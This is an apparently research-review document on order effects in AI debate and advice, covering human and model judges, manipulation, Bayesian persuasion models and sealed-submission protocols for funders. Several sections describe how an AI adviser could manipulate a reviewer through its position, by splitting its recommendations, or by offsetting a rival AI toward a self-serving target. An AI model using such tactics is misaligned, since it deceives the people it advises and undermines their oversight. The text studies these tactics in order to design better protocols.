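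Participants read the six-turn debate but not the story. Each side described the events, then argued for its accusation, then rebutted the other side's. Participants had to read the turns in order, and a timer stopped them from skipping ahead. They gave one verdict at the end and earned $4.50, plus a 50-cent bonus if the verdict was right.

When the true side spoke first, 63% of participants were right, compared with 41% when it spoke second. One side used a rhetorical manipulation in 64 of the 68 debates. The gap was larger in the other four, which 72 people read. In those, 75% were right when the true side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second, and 71% of these readers sided with the first speaker.

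Overall, participants were right about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The debates did little to help them find the culprit, so the speaking order may have influenced them more. A reviewer who can check the claims might depend less on who speaks first.

The opening turns may also have favoured the first speaker. Each side had to stick to the facts of the story but chose the ones that suited it, so participants first learned about the case from one side's selection. The funder's reviewer could avoid this by reading the proposal before the debate.

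### Speaking order or a different story

Liu and colleagues consider speaking order balanced because the true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. But the order never changed within a story, so nobody read the debate about the missing diamond necklace with the innocent suspect's accuser speaking first. The apparent effect of order could therefore come from differences between the stories.

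The table compares verdicts on the debates with votes by the website's readers, who had read the full stories. The debate figures cover only the 242 participants whose written explanations the researchers analysed. The website figures show the culprit's share of the "guilty" votes for the two suspects in the debate.

| Story | True side spoke | Right after reading a debate | Culprit's share of website votes |
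|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | first | 72% | 84% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | first | 66% | 53% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | second | 29% | 58% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | second | 51% | 86% |

Liu and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for the effect of speaking order. Their calculation treats each participant as a separate test, but there were only four stories, and everyone who read about the same story saw the same side speak first. If order made no difference and the researchers had randomly picked two stories in which the true side would speak first, those two would still have had the most correct verdicts one time in six.

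The website votes make it less likely that the stories explain the gap. Each pair contains one story that readers found fairly easy and one they found hard. On average, the culprit received 68% of the votes in stories where the true side opened and 72% in the others. If difficulty for these readers fully explained the gap, debate participants should have done slightly better when the true side spoke second.

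A debate that leaves out or obscures the best clue, however, can be harder than the story behind it. In the necklace debates, the best clue was the marks that the culprit's high heels left in the bedroom carpet. Of the participants who explained their verdict mainly by physical evidence, 85% were right, compared with 25% of the others. Participants rarely mentioned physical evidence in the two stories where the true side spoke second. The debates about those stories may have given them fewer useful clues.

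Another check comes from six language models that read the same plain debates while the researchers were preparing the experiment. The models picked the culprit in 5 of 12 verdicts when the true side spoke first and in 8 of 12 when it spoke second, so at least for the models, the truth was no easier to spot in debates that the true side opened. The models sided with the first speaker in 9 of 24 verdicts, while people did so in 51 of 72.

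This comparison suggests that people favour the first speaker more than models do, even when both read the same text. But it covers four debates and six models, and some of the models come from the same company and are likely to make similar mistakes. Liu and colleagues had planned to compare people with models but dropped the comparison from their analysis.

Together, the two checks make it fairly plausible that there is a real first-speaker advantage among people. They can't show how large it is, because neither varies the order within a story.

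### Manipulation that nobody answers

The experiment mainly tested four kinds of manipulation. In the anchoring version, a speaker kept using one fact from its opening as the standard for judging everything else. Other speakers used logical fallacies, professional-sounding jargon or a longer argument. Each manipulation appeared on the true side in some debates and on the false side in others.

Participants chose the first speaker 67% of the time when it used a manipulation and 50% of the time when its opponent did. The average shift towards the manipulating side is half of this difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

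| Manipulation | Shift towards the side that used it |
|---|---|
| longer argument | 11.1 points |
| anchoring | 9.2 points |
| jargon | 7.2 points |
| logical fallacies | 7.1 points |

None of the four types had a statistically significant effect on its own. Only 72 to 76 people saw each type, which is too few to tell whether some work better than others.

Manipulation seems to have mainly helped the second speaker. In debates without manipulation, 71% of participants chose the first speaker. That share fell to 50% when the second speaker used a manipulation, but was 67% when the first speaker used one. This pattern is tentative because so few people read the debates without manipulation. Still, a first speaker who is already ahead may have less to gain from manipulation.

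The 8.6-point shift may not be typical of rhetoric in general, because Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of the six models towards the manipulating side and none away from it. The longer argument also contained an additional reason and supporting facts, so a participant who found it more convincing may simply have been weighing the evidence.

To make a manipulated debate, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments and left the other side's text as it was in the plain version, so the opposing side never responded to the manipulation. If a speaker falsely claimed that there were only two possible explanations, its opponent couldn't point this out. The debates therefore don't test the researchers' argument that rhetoric can sway people even when an opponent has the chance to respond. A live opponent might have exposed some of the tricks.

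The fixed texts also limited the second speaker's advantage from replying. Each model had to rebut a set statement of the other side's accusation, not what the other side actually said. The second speaker had the last word but could not use it to answer the first speaker's rebuttal. If the first-speaker effect is real, it is therefore closer to an advantage of position alone than to the combined effect of position and reply in a live debate.

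### Whether people noticed the manipulation

After giving their verdicts, participants answered questions about biased arguments. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 55% reported noticing some bias, but so did 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% correctly named the manipulating side, and 11% identified the type of manipulation. The longer argument was the easiest to recognise, but only 21% of participants identified it.

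The 88 people who correctly named the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else who had read a manipulated debate. Recognising the manipulation may have helped them resist it. But they answered the questions after giving their verdict, so rejecting a side's argument may also have made them more willing to call it biased.

These 88 people found the culprit about as often as the others did (52% of the time, against 51%). The manipulation appeared as often on the true side as on the false one, so distrusting the side that used it could mislead people as easily as help them. A reviewer who discounts every argument containing jargon will sometimes discount the better one.

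Experience did not seem to help either. Participants who said they were familiar with the type of manipulation they faced followed it about as often as those who were not. Those who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% of those who knew them little, though the difference was barely statistically significant. The most confident participants were right less than half the time.

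### A model judge and the second speaker

An experiment with a language model as judge seems to show the opposite order effect. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated 145 moral questions and matters of opinion. One was whether a scientist should keep working on a project after realising that the military will probably use it for mass destruction. Each model gave three speeches of up to about 200 words. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and now old model, decided which had made the better case.

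In the sequential debates, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. o3 won 76% of those debates, so the difference in strength may have reduced the effect of speaking order.

Carro and colleagues attribute the result to the judge's bias towards the second speaker. But the instructions in the paper's appendix show that the first speaker always chose which answer to defend, and the second speaker had to defend the other. The result may therefore also reflect how the first speakers made their choice.

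Before choosing an answer, the opener read a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to suggest someone who would disagree with that model's own beliefs. Models often defended the answer that the described judge would prefer. The actual judge had no such personality and was simply instructed to be objective, so the opener may have chosen its answer to suit the fictional judge.

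Carro and colleagues repeated each debate with the other model choosing its answer and opening, and argue that this rules out any effect of who defended which answer. The repeat doesn't rule this out if both models choose the same answer. Suppose model A opens by arguing that the scientist should continue, and model B argues that she should stop. In the repeat, B opens and also chooses to argue for continuing, so A has to argue for stopping. Each model has opened once and defended both answers, but the opener has argued for continuing both times. A judge who thinks the scientist should stop will choose the second speaker twice, even if speaking order has no influence.

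The judge seems to have had firm preferences. Across the 12 sequential debates on each question, it chose the same answer 86% of the time on average. In the simultaneous debates, models also did better when they defended an answer that matched their beliefs. If the judge tended to share those beliefs, models that spoke first and abandoned them often took the losing side.

Some invented numbers show how large this effect could be. Suppose the judge chooses its preferred answer in 86% of debates, and openers defend the other answer 60% of the time. The second speaker's share of wins would then be:

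(0.6 × 0.86) + (0.4 × 0.14) ≈ 57%

Each pairing had 290 debates, so the second speaker would win about 166 instead of the 145 expected by chance. The paper's test would show a clear second-speaker advantage even with a judge that ignored the order. The real figure for openers may be higher or lower, so the calculation doesn't show that the whole effect came from the choice of answer.

Even if the second-speaker advantage is real, it could come from being read second, from having an extra chance to reply, or from both. The second speaker had read all of its opponent's speeches before giving its last one, and the opponent could not answer that last speech. Carro and colleagues also ran simultaneous debates and showed the judge each one with the speeches in both orders. They averaged the results across the two orders, which removes the effect of position from the ranking of the models. Comparing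 the two orders instead would show whether this judge favoured the second speech when neither side had an extra chance to reply.

### Human judges in balanced debates

Most other debate experiments with human judges show little about the effect of speaking order, because researchers designed them to cancel it out. Earlier experiments led by Julian Michael and Akbir Khan used simultaneous debates for this reason. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) did the same in a study of 507 people and several language models.

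Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. In the main comparison, each person chose one of two statements, read a debate about them and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% afterwards. When a single AI instead argued for one answer and took questions, accuracy was 51% before and 49% afterwards, which was not a reliable change.

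The experimenters presented each debate in two versions, with the speeches in opposite orders, and their main results average the two. The gain in accuracy therefore shows that debates can help people when neither side consistently comes first. It doesn't show whether an individual reader favoured the first or second speech, because opposite errors in the two versions could cancel out.

Carro and colleagues avoided sequential debate because their earlier experiment had suggested that it favours the second speaker. That was sensible, but the judge in that experiment was a language model, and the detective debates suggest that people may favour the first speaker. The new experiment gives another reason not to assume that people and models react alike. Debate helped people on average. Among models that started without assigned beliefs, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but seemed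 to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be chance.

### Separating the explanations

The detective and moral debates differ in several ways, any of which could help explain why they favoured opposite speakers.

| | Detective debates | Moral debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | people | one language model |
| Question | factual, with a known answer | moral, or a matter of opinion |
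| Second speaker's chance to reply | no more than the first speaker's | one more speech than the first speaker could answer |
| Who chose the opener's side | the researchers | the opener |
| Speaker who did better | first | second |

The type of judge is a plausible explanation, since people and models also disagreed about the four plain detective debates. People read a long text once and may remember its opening account best, whereas a model has the whole debate available when it answers. The extra reply is just as plausible an explanation, because the advantage of replying could outweigh the advantage of speaking position in the moral debates but would hardly arise in the detective ones. The type of question may also matter, because a judge can answer a moral question from existing views, but participants in the detective experiment knew nothing about the crime until the first speaker described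 it.

The detective debates offer an unusually simple way to test the effect of position. Neither side's text responds to the other's exact words, so an experimenter could swap the two speeches in each stage, probably with only minor edits, and show them to new participants. Position would explain the original result if most people still chose the first speaker, while the stories would explain it if they chose the same suspect as before.

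To separate position from reply, an experiment would need both simultaneous and sequential debates on the same questions. Each simultaneous debate would appear in both orders, and each side would open one of two newly written sequential debates. The researchers, not the opener, would assign the sides. The advantage of reply could then be estimated like this:

advantage of reply = second speaker's win rate in sequential debates − second speaker's win rate in simultaneous debates

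In the simultaneous debates, "second speaker" means the side whose speech appears second in each round. If that side won 40% of the simultaneous debates and 55% of the sequential ones (invented figures), the extra reply would have raised its win rate by 15 percentage points. An experimenter who ran only the sequential debates would see the second speaker's small advantage but miss the larger disadvantage of appearing second.

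A new experiment should have people and models judge the same debates, some about facts and some about moral questions. If the two earlier experiments disagree because of the type of judge, people and models should favour different speakers even when the format and questions are the same. The experiment would also need dozens of questions, because adding more readers to four stories can't show whether the result would hold for a fifth.

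## Whether an adviser gains by choosing its position

In the detective and moral debates, the researchers decided who spoke first. In practice, an adviser may have some control over its position. A developer can make an AI system answer immediately or wait, and a company that supplies one of the advisers may also design the screen where the reviewer reads all the recommendations. An adviser gains from a position if that position brings the reviewer's final judgement closer to the result the adviser favours than another position would.

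No position is best in general. How much an adviser gains by choosing its position depends on how the reviewer combines the recommendations and whether advisers can revise theirs after reading one another's.

### One approval against two rejections

Suppose one adviser recommends approval with a strength of +0.6, two recommend rejection with a strength of −0.6 each, and the reviewer's opinion starts at 0.5. If she follows the belief-adjustment model step by step and is fully sensitive to the recommendations, an approval moves her opinion 60% of the way to 1, and a rejection moves it 60% of the way to 0.

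Approval first: 0.5 → 0.8 → 0.32 → 0.128

Approval in the middle: 0.5 → 0.2 → 0.68 → 0.272

Approval last: 0.5 → 0.2 → 0.08 → 0.632

Now suppose she forms her opinion from the first recommendation, then adjusts it once using the average of the other two. If the approval comes first, she starts at 0.8 and the two rejections lower her to 0.32. If a rejection comes first, she starts at 0.2 and stays there, because the remaining approval and rejection average to zero.

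| Place of the approving adviser | Step by step | Anchored on the first item | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.128 | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| middle | 0.272 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| last | 0.632 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The last column assumes independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time. The approving adviser should go last if the reviewer judges step by step, and first if she anchors on what she reads first. Its position makes no difference if she follows Bayes' rule.

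These figures are illustrations, not estimates of how real reviewers behave. If the step-by-step reviewer were half as sensitive, she would end at 0.32, 0.38 or 0.47. Going last would still be best for the approving adviser, but the reviewer would no longer end above 0.5.

If an adviser doesn't know how the reviewer judges, going last leads to a higher expected final judgement than going first as long as there is more than about a 19% chance that she judges step by step, because position matters most in that case. But the rejecting advisers have the same reason to go last, and only one adviser can.

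The last place is also useless if the reviewer stops reading before she reaches it. Suppose she stops once she is 80% sure either way. If the first recommendation is an approval, her probability that approval is right rises to 80% and she approves without reading the rejections; if it is a rejection, that probability falls to 20% and she rejects. The first adviser therefore decides the outcome, even though she weighs each recommendation she reads as before.

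### Advisers who commit to a way of reporting

If a reviewer follows Bayes' rule and reads everything, moving a finished recommendation to a different position does not affect the reviewer's conclusion. An adviser's position can still matter if it affects what the adviser writes. Economists study this in models of sequential persuasion, in which several advisers take turns trying to influence one rational decision maker.

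In these models, each adviser publishes a reporting rule before anyone knows the result. The rule sets the probability of each report in each possible state of the world, and the adviser must report whatever the rule produces. A developer could come close to this commitment by publishing an AI adviser's instructions and test procedure and locking them before the adviser sees any proposal.

An adviser that commits in advance to a rule for its recommendations can influence even a reviewer who knows the rule. Suppose 30% of proposals are sound and the reviewer approves any proposal that is at least 50% likely to be sound. A single adviser that favours approval commits to a test that passes every sound proposal and three in seven of the unsound ones. The test passes 60% of all proposals, and half of those are sound, so the reviewer approves everything that passes. She would have approved only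 30% of proposals if the test had passed only the sound ones.

A second adviser, which favours rejection, may follow the first. The proposals that passed the first adviser are exactly 50% likely to be sound, so the second can add a weak test that proves a few of them sound and leaves the rest just under 50%. The reviewer then rejects nearly all of them. The first adviser therefore does best by revealing the truth, which gets 30% of proposals approved. If the rejecting adviser goes first, the approving adviser could exploit any doubt it left, so the rejecting adviser also reveals the truth, and neither gains by choosing its position.

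This example agrees with a more general result. Wu (2021), in *Sequential Bayesian Persuasion*, shows that when there are two advisers and one's gain is always the other's loss, there is always an equilibrium in which the reviewer learns the truth. In an equilibrium, no adviser can gain by changing only its own strategy.

Li and Norman (2021), in *Sequential persuasion*, give a condition under which the reviewer learns the whole truth in every equilibrium, with any number of advisers. It concerns the beliefs at the corners of the regions in which each option is best for her. At every such belief that leaves her uncertain, at least one adviser would prefer that she knew the whole truth. The condition does not depend on the order of the advisers, so a funder that can pick suitably opposed advisers can put them in any order.

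Order can matter when the advisers' interests partly overlap. In one of Li and Norman's examples, there are two possible states and four possible actions. Suppose the decision maker starts out 80% sure of one state. By their results, she would learn the following:

| Advisers | What the decision maker ends up believing |
|---|---|
| the original adviser alone | certain of the state 60% of the time, otherwise 50% |
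| a new adviser after the original one | certain of the state 40% of the time, otherwise 67% |
| a new adviser before the original one | always certain |

Adding an adviser after the original one leaves the reviewer certain less often. The original adviser would sometimes prefer to leave her belief at 50%, but the new one would then add a test that moved it to either 0 or 67%. To avoid this, the original adviser discloses less. When the new adviser goes first, it has to anticipate an unwelcome response from the original, so it reveals everything.

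Li and Norman prove part of this pattern in general. Except when advisers' preferences tie exactly, adding an adviser at the beginning never makes the result less informative, but adding one later can. They also find that the last adviser tends to do better when advisers take turns than when they all choose their tests simultaneously, because it can add to the earlier tests and no one can add to its own. Earlier advisers may gain or lose from taking turns.

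The reviewer never learns less when the advisers choose their tests simultaneously than when they take turns, although with more than two possible states it may be impossible to say which arrangement is more informative. This comparison assumes that advisers do not choose between tests at random and can link the results of their tests in any way. Li and Norman describe cases where one of these assumptions fails and taking turns is more informative.

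Their advisers also start with no private information, know one another's preferences and can reveal as much as they like in one turn. Real advisers have limited evidence and space, so these results describe the effects of strategy alone.

### Committing first and speaking first

An adviser can commit early to a rule for what it will say and still speak late. *Order of Commitments in Bayesian Persuasion with Partial-informed Senders* (Su and Subramanian, 2022) fixes the order in which two advisers speak and varies the order in which they commit. Each adviser knows a different part of the truth, and together they know all of it. The reviewer benefits only if she picks the option that matches the truth.

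In the simplest example, the correct option is one of four squares in a two-by-two grid. One adviser knows whether it is in the top or bottom row and speaks first. The other knows whether it is on the left or right and speaks after hearing the first report. The first speaker gains most if the reviewer picks the top right square and nothing if she picks either square in the bottom row. The second speaker gains most from the bottom right square and second most from the top right.

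If the first speaker commits first, it reports "top" whenever that is true and in two-thirds of the cases when it isn't. It can exaggerate this much because the second speaker's best response is to help steer the reviewer to the top right.

If the second speaker commits first, it can threaten to withhold that help by committing to say "right" whenever the first speaker says "top", regardless of what it knows. The reviewer would then have to rely on the first speaker alone, and if that speaker still exaggerated in two-thirds of cases, she would pick the bottom left. To keep her in the top row, the first speaker has to exaggerate in only half of the cases. By committing first, the second speaker gets this concession and keeps the advantage of speaking last.

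Su and Subramanian show that the order of commitment changes the payoffs under two main conditions and some technical ones. The advisers must be willing to cooperate in steering the reviewer in some cases, but disagree about how far to go. The second adviser must also be able to make a credible threat that limits what the first can do. If the advisers never cooperate, or never disagree about the cases in which they cooperate, the order makes no difference unless the reviewer's way of breaking ties depends on her beliefs.

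The result assumes that the first speaker can't avoid the threat by swapping the meanings of its words, for example by saying "bottom" to mean "top". An AI adviser with fixed, published instructions about how to respond to another adviser could in principle make such a threat, but only if its developer couldn't change the instructions later.

### Biased experts who cannot commit

Most experts don't publicly commit to a rule for what they will say. In 2001 the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan modelled a decision maker who consults two experts in turn, with the second hearing the first before speaking. Both experts know the truth and have a known bias, and neither loses anything by speaking.

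A decision maker who consults two experts biased in the same direction gains nothing over consulting one. If the experts are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps. A single round of advice does not reveal everything, but an extra round for rebuttal can let the decision maker learn the truth.

Li and Norman find that extra turns usually add nothing, because their advisers must publish their test results and can prove as much in one turn as in two. Krishna and Morgan's experts can only make claims, and a rebuttal changes which claims they can safely make, so extra turns can matter. Today's AI advisers usually make claims too, but one that attaches a calculation or document the reviewer can check comes closer to publishing a test result.

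### Advisers who want to be right

An adviser may gain from its place in the sequence even if it doesn't care whether the reviewer approves or rejects. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, model experts who speak in turn and care only about appearing well informed. Everyone later sees who was right. An expert who contradicts a strong consensus will probably turn out to be wrong, so these experts follow one another, as the advisers in a cascade do.

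An AI adviser rewarded in training for giving the right answer might behave the same way, so the model may apply to it even if it does not care about its reputation.

A common remedy is to let the least expert person speak first, so that senior people don't silence junior ones. Ottaviani and Sørensen trace the idea to the Talmud's rules for capital cases and show that it can fail. In one of their examples, four experts are right about 62%, 64%, 74% and 83% of the time. Suppose they are judging a proposal with an even chance of being sound, and the three weaker experts find it sound while the best finds it unsound. Together, the four findings make the proposal 62.5% likely to be sound.

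If the experts speak from weakest to strongest, the first two approve, and the probability rises to 75%. The third expert would now approve whatever it had found, so listeners learn nothing from its approval. The best expert then rejects, the probability falls to 37.5%, and the reviewer makes the wrong choice given what the four experts know. If the last two swap places, the best expert's rejection lowers the probability to 37.5% before the weaker one speaks. The weaker expert's recommendation now depends on what it found, so its approval is informative, and the probability rises to 62.5%.

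No simple rule about order works for every group. With five experts of nearly equal ability, any two who agree at the start can keep the other three from revealing their own findings, and no order guarantees the decision that all five findings would support. Ottaviani and Sørensen also construct a group in which making one member more accurate leads to worse decisions, even when the organiser chooses the best order for the new group.

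Simultaneous reports avoid the problem when the proposal starts with an even chance of being sound, because each expert then reports its own finding. They can do worse than sequential reports when the starting odds are uneven. Suppose a proposal is 70% likely to be sound, one expert is right 65% of the time, and another is right 75% of the time. Without hearing the better expert, the weaker one would always say "sound", since even a contrary finding would leave the probability at 56%. If the better expert speaks first and says "unsound", the probability drops to 44%, and the weaker expert's report becomes useful because it would then match its own finding.

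A biased expert can sometimes keep a discussion informative for longer. When opinion strongly favours approval, most experts with doubts will withhold them, but one with a known interest in rejection may still report them. If that expert recommends approval, the recommendation is convincing because it goes against the expert's interest. But an expert so biased that it always recommends rejection gives the reviewer no information.

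If a developer scores an AI adviser on accuracy, the adviser has a reason to answer late, because it can then use the other advisers' answers. This doesn't necessarily help the reviewer, because the late answer may be more accurate than one the adviser would have given alone but add less to what she already knows.

### Waiting for a better moment

A reviewer can benefit from letting advisers choose when to speak. *Information aggregation and the order of speech* models two experts of different ability who care about their careers and can speak in either of two periods. The decision maker does better when the experts choose their timing than under any fixed order. One possible explanation is that the choice carries information, because an expert with more reason to be confident may be more willing to go first.

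Competitive debaters care about position. In Public Forum, an American form of school debate, teams compete in a coin flip for the chance to speak second. Rostrum's *The Other Side of the Coin (Flip)* (2012), an article for debate coaches, describes as only about half true the common belief that the second team has all the power because it gets the last word and can choose its final points with hindsight. The article is coaching advice and doesn't provide evidence of which position wins more often.

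Unlike a debate judge, who has to listen to the last speech, a reviewer may skip the last recommendation. In a study by Liu and Sinchaisri, participants had to type a code to see a second AI's advice. They did so in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and 25% when it had ten. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained the second AI's advice in ten rounds with the longer code.

When participants had eight seconds to type a ten-character code, they attempted it in 42% of rounds and succeeded in 20%. The codes became harder as the experiment went on, so fatigue and differences between the tasks may explain part of the decline. Still, an adviser that waits to go last risks not being read, and a company that controls the screen can reduce a rival's influence by putting the rival's advice one click further away.

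### Splitting a recommendation

An adviser with several points can make them all at once or spread them out. In the belief-adjustment model, splitting doesn't help if it divides the strength evenly. A reviewer whose belief starts at 0.5 moves to 0.8 after one approval of +0.6, but only to 0.755 after two of +0.3. Two approvals move her further than one of +0.6 only if each has a strength above about 0.37. This could happen if she responds more to the number of recommendations than to their strength.

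An adviser that doesn't know how the reviewer judges can also protect itself by splitting its approval. Suppose the approving adviser gives one approval of +0.3 before the two rejections and another after them. The averaging reviewer now forms her opinion from the first approval and adjusts for the average of the other three items.

| What the approving adviser does | Step by step | Anchored on the first item |
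|---|---|---|
| gives the whole recommendation first | 0.128 | 0.32 |
| gives the whole recommendation last | 0.632 | 0.2 |
| gives half first and half last | 0.373 | 0.455 |

An adviser that splits its recommendation in two gives up some of the gain from going last with a step-by-step reviewer, but it avoids the worst result with either type of reviewer. With an averaging reviewer, splitting even does better than going first, because the second approval reduces the weight of the rejections in the average. These advantages depend on the reviewer treating the halves as separate items, and may disappear if she notices that they come from one adviser and combines them.

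An adviser has much less room to gain by choosing its position when the reviewer is fully rational. Li and Norman show that giving an adviser an additional turn before its last one does not change which beliefs the decision maker can end up with. If three advisers speak in the order 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, the possible final beliefs are the same as for the order 1, 3, 2. An adviser gains nothing by holding evidence back for a later turn, because the others anticipate it.

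The order of a speaker's arguments can also matter when speakers dislike losing ground more than they like gaining it. *Effective persuasion* (2011) models two such speakers with hard evidence. In this model, the opening speaker should begin with weaker arguments, and the other should answer weak arguments with weak ones and strong arguments with strong ones. An AI adviser would follow this strategy only if its developer had given it goals of that kind, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that a strategic speaker always leads with its best point.

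### Defining the question first

An adviser can gain from an extra turn at the very beginning if it also keeps its later turn and there are at least three possible states of the world. This is an exception to the finding that extra turns are useless. The later advisers' interests determine which beliefs can last to the end, but the first adviser chooses among those beliefs. Li and Norman compare this to agenda-setting power in politics.

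Suppose a proposal might be outstanding, modest but useful, or unworkable. The adviser that goes first could run a test that separates either the outstanding proposals or the unworkable ones from the rest. Both tests are honest, but they leave the reviewer uncertain about different things, and she may make different decisions about the modest proposals. If there are only two possible states, the adviser can't choose which one to single out, because any test that separates one also separates the other, and the advantage of going first disappears.

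Giving up a later turn to go first can be a mistake, because the adviser loses its chance to respond. An adviser may therefore do best by writing the brief that every other adviser works from and also commenting at the end. An AI system that summarises the application for the reviewer and later recommends a decision has both turns.

An opening frame can also influence a real reviewer by changing what she notices and how she interprets it, which the theory leaves out. The experiments on competing political frames suggest that the frame's advantage may not last if she soon reads a good opposing argument.

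### Systems that learn how people respond to sequences

An adviser can exploit order effects without a theory of them. In 2020 Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan published experiments in which a machine-learning system learned to steer people's choices. They trained a neural network to predict what people would do next in a simple task, trained a second system to influence this simulated person, and then tested the second system on real people.

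In one task, people repeatedly chose between two options, and a system controlled when each gave a reward. It had to assign the same number of rewards to both, so it could favour one only through timing. People chose the promoted option about 70% of the time. In another task, people had to respond to one symbol and hold back when they saw another. The system changed the order of the symbols, which raised the number of mistakes by roughly a quarter.

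These systems controlled rewards and symbols, not recommendations, and they could learn from many quick, similar choices. A reviewer who decides a few grants a year produces too little data for this kind of learning. One who decides hundreds of similar cases a week could produce enough, especially if the adviser's developer records what she read, in what order, and what she decided. A system trained to increase the share of its recommendations that she accepts might then learn to answer early or late, even if nobody intended it to.

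More recent work on strategic AI advice looks at what an adviser says when it expects the reviewer to get a second opinion. In Liu and Sinchaisri's 2026 model, an adviser tries to bring a person's final estimate as close as possible to a target. The target may be the truth or something that suits the adviser. The person might also ask a personal AI, such as a chatbot, whose answer the adviser can predict. The adviser's best recommendation is:

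recommendation = target + (target − person's own estimate) / r + Δ × (target − personal AI's estimate)

Here r is the person's trust in the adviser relative to her own estimate. Δ, which measures how strongly the adviser pushes against the personal AI, is:

Δ = (1 + 1/r) × p × t / [(1 − p) × (1 + t)² + p]

In this formula, p is the probability that she asks the personal AI, and t is her trust in it relative to her combined trust in the adviser and herself.

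Suppose the adviser wants her to estimate a project's cost at 110, she already thinks it is 110, and the personal AI will say 140. She trusts all three estimates equally, so r is 1 and t is 0.5. If she is certain to ask the personal AI, the adviser should say 80, because the average of 110, 80 and 140 is 110. If there is a 50% chance she will ask, it should say about 101. Her final estimate will then be about 105 if she doesn't ask and 117 if she does, so the adviser misses its target either way.

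The adviser pushes hardest when the person trusts the personal AI moderately, because there is little to offset when trust is low and pushing has little effect when trust is very high. The adviser's expected loss is zero if it knows whether the person will ask. In this example, the loss is greatest when the chance that she will ask is 60%.

The adviser in this model makes its recommendation without seeing the other one, but it can predict the other recommendation and respond to it. This gives it some of the advantage of going last. Prediction is easier when the rival is a widely available AI system, because the adviser's developer can often put the same question to that system.

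Liu and Sinchaisri also tested a simple version of this strategy. When the personal AI's number was too high by some amount, they made the other AI's number too low by the same amount, and vice versa, so the average of the two was always correct. Participants' final forecasts were off by 24.9 on average with this strategy and by 30.3 with unadjusted advice, but the difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 15.4 better to 4.5 worse). Errors remained because participants kept some weight on their own forecasts and did not weight the two AIs equally.

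The researchers could balance the errors so neatly because they knew the right answers. A real adviser would have to estimate them, and if its estimate was wrong, it could push the reviewer away from a personal AI that was right.

### Whether an informed reviewer can discount the position

One reply to these worries is that a reviewer who knows an adviser chose its position can allow for that choice. This works best when she can tell what the choice reveals about the adviser.

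Suppose half of all advisers are honest and right 80% of the time, and the other half recommend approval whatever they find. If the reviewer can't tell them apart, an approval multiplies the odds that a proposal is sound by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If the biased advisers always choose the last place and the honest ones choose it a third of the time, an adviser in last place has a 75% chance of being biased, and its approval multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. If honest advisers also always chose the last place, the reviewer would learn nothing from the choice, and an approval from that position would again multiply the odds by 1.5.

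She can also learn from an adviser's failure to make a good case. Suppose an adviser waited until it had read every objection and then answered the main one badly. If a sound proposal would probably have had a good answer, she should count the bad one against the proposal. Dickson, Hafer and Landa point out that an audience can draw this kind of conclusion from an unconvincing argument only in some settings. For instance, if the answer depends on confidential data that the adviser couldn't quote, she may learn very little from a weak reply.

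If the recommendation is a number, the reviewer could even undo the adviser's strategy. In the cost example, she could work back from the recommendation of 101 to the target of 110 if she knew the formula and all its inputs. The model assumes that she takes the recommendation at face value instead. An adviser that expected her to work back to the target would have a reason to change its recommendation again. Even if she recovers the target, it helps her only if it is an honest estimate of the truth.

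It is harder for a reviewer to correct for her own order effect. If she ends at 0.632 after reading the approval last, she may suspect that its position influenced her, but to get back to 0.2 she would have to know how strongly she reacts to late items and how reliable each adviser is. If she guesses wrongly, she may correct too little, or correct for recency when her problem is primacy. Warnings have not removed anchoring in experiments, and most participants in the detective debates couldn't say which side had used a manipulation, so there is little reason to expect that warning her about order effects will be enough.

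Discounting an adviser's report cannot recover information that the order kept every adviser from disclosing. In models of sequential persuasion, the decision makers know every adviser's interests and place in the order, and they interpret every report correctly. They can still learn less in one order than in another, because the advisers disclose less.

No AI adviser chose its own position in the experiments on AI advice by Liu and Sinchaisri, Tsuchiya and Baba, or Wang and colleagues. A direct test would fix the text of every recommendation and randomly assign reviewers to three groups. In the first group, the adviser's position would be random. In the second, the adviser would choose its position without the reviewers knowing, and in the third, the reviewers would know that it had chosen. The difference between the first and second groups would measure what the adviser gains by choosing,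 and the difference between the second and third would measure how much of that gain is lost when reviewers know about the choice.

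## Protocols that fix how recommendations are ordered and shown

Reviewers can rarely correct for an order effect themselves. An organisation may therefore prefer to control what the advisers see while they write their recommendations, and the order, layout and wording in which the reviewer sees those recommendations.

### Sealed submission

A funder can keep each AI adviser's recommendation sealed until all of them are in, mostly by restricting what the advisers can access. It gives each adviser the proposal in a separate session, with no shared memory and no way to look up the other answers, and opens all the recommendations together. The funder should also fix in advance how many times each adviser may run, so that staff can't rerun a dissenting adviser until it agrees with the rest.

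If rival companies don't trust the funder to keep their answers secret, each company can first publish a hash of its recommendation, a short code calculated from the text. Any later change to the text would give a different code. The companies publish the texts once all the codes are public. Each text should include a random string of characters, because otherwise a rival could calculate the codes for "approve" and "reject" and see which one matched.

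Sealing prevents information cascades because no adviser can see an earlier verdict and follow it. It also stops a later adviser from building its case around the weak points in an earlier one.

Even when the recommendations are sealed, the reviewer still reads one before the others and may anchor on it. Sealing also does not make the advisers independent. They can make the same mistake in separate sessions if they share training data or if staff send them all the same prompt about possible losses.

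An adviser may be able to respond to a rival's answer without seeing it. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, the adviser pushes against a personal AI whose answer it can predict, and it uses the same strategy with adjusted weights when it can predict the answer only in part. The funder can make prediction harder by not telling advisers who else is on the panel, though a developer might guess that a popular model is included.

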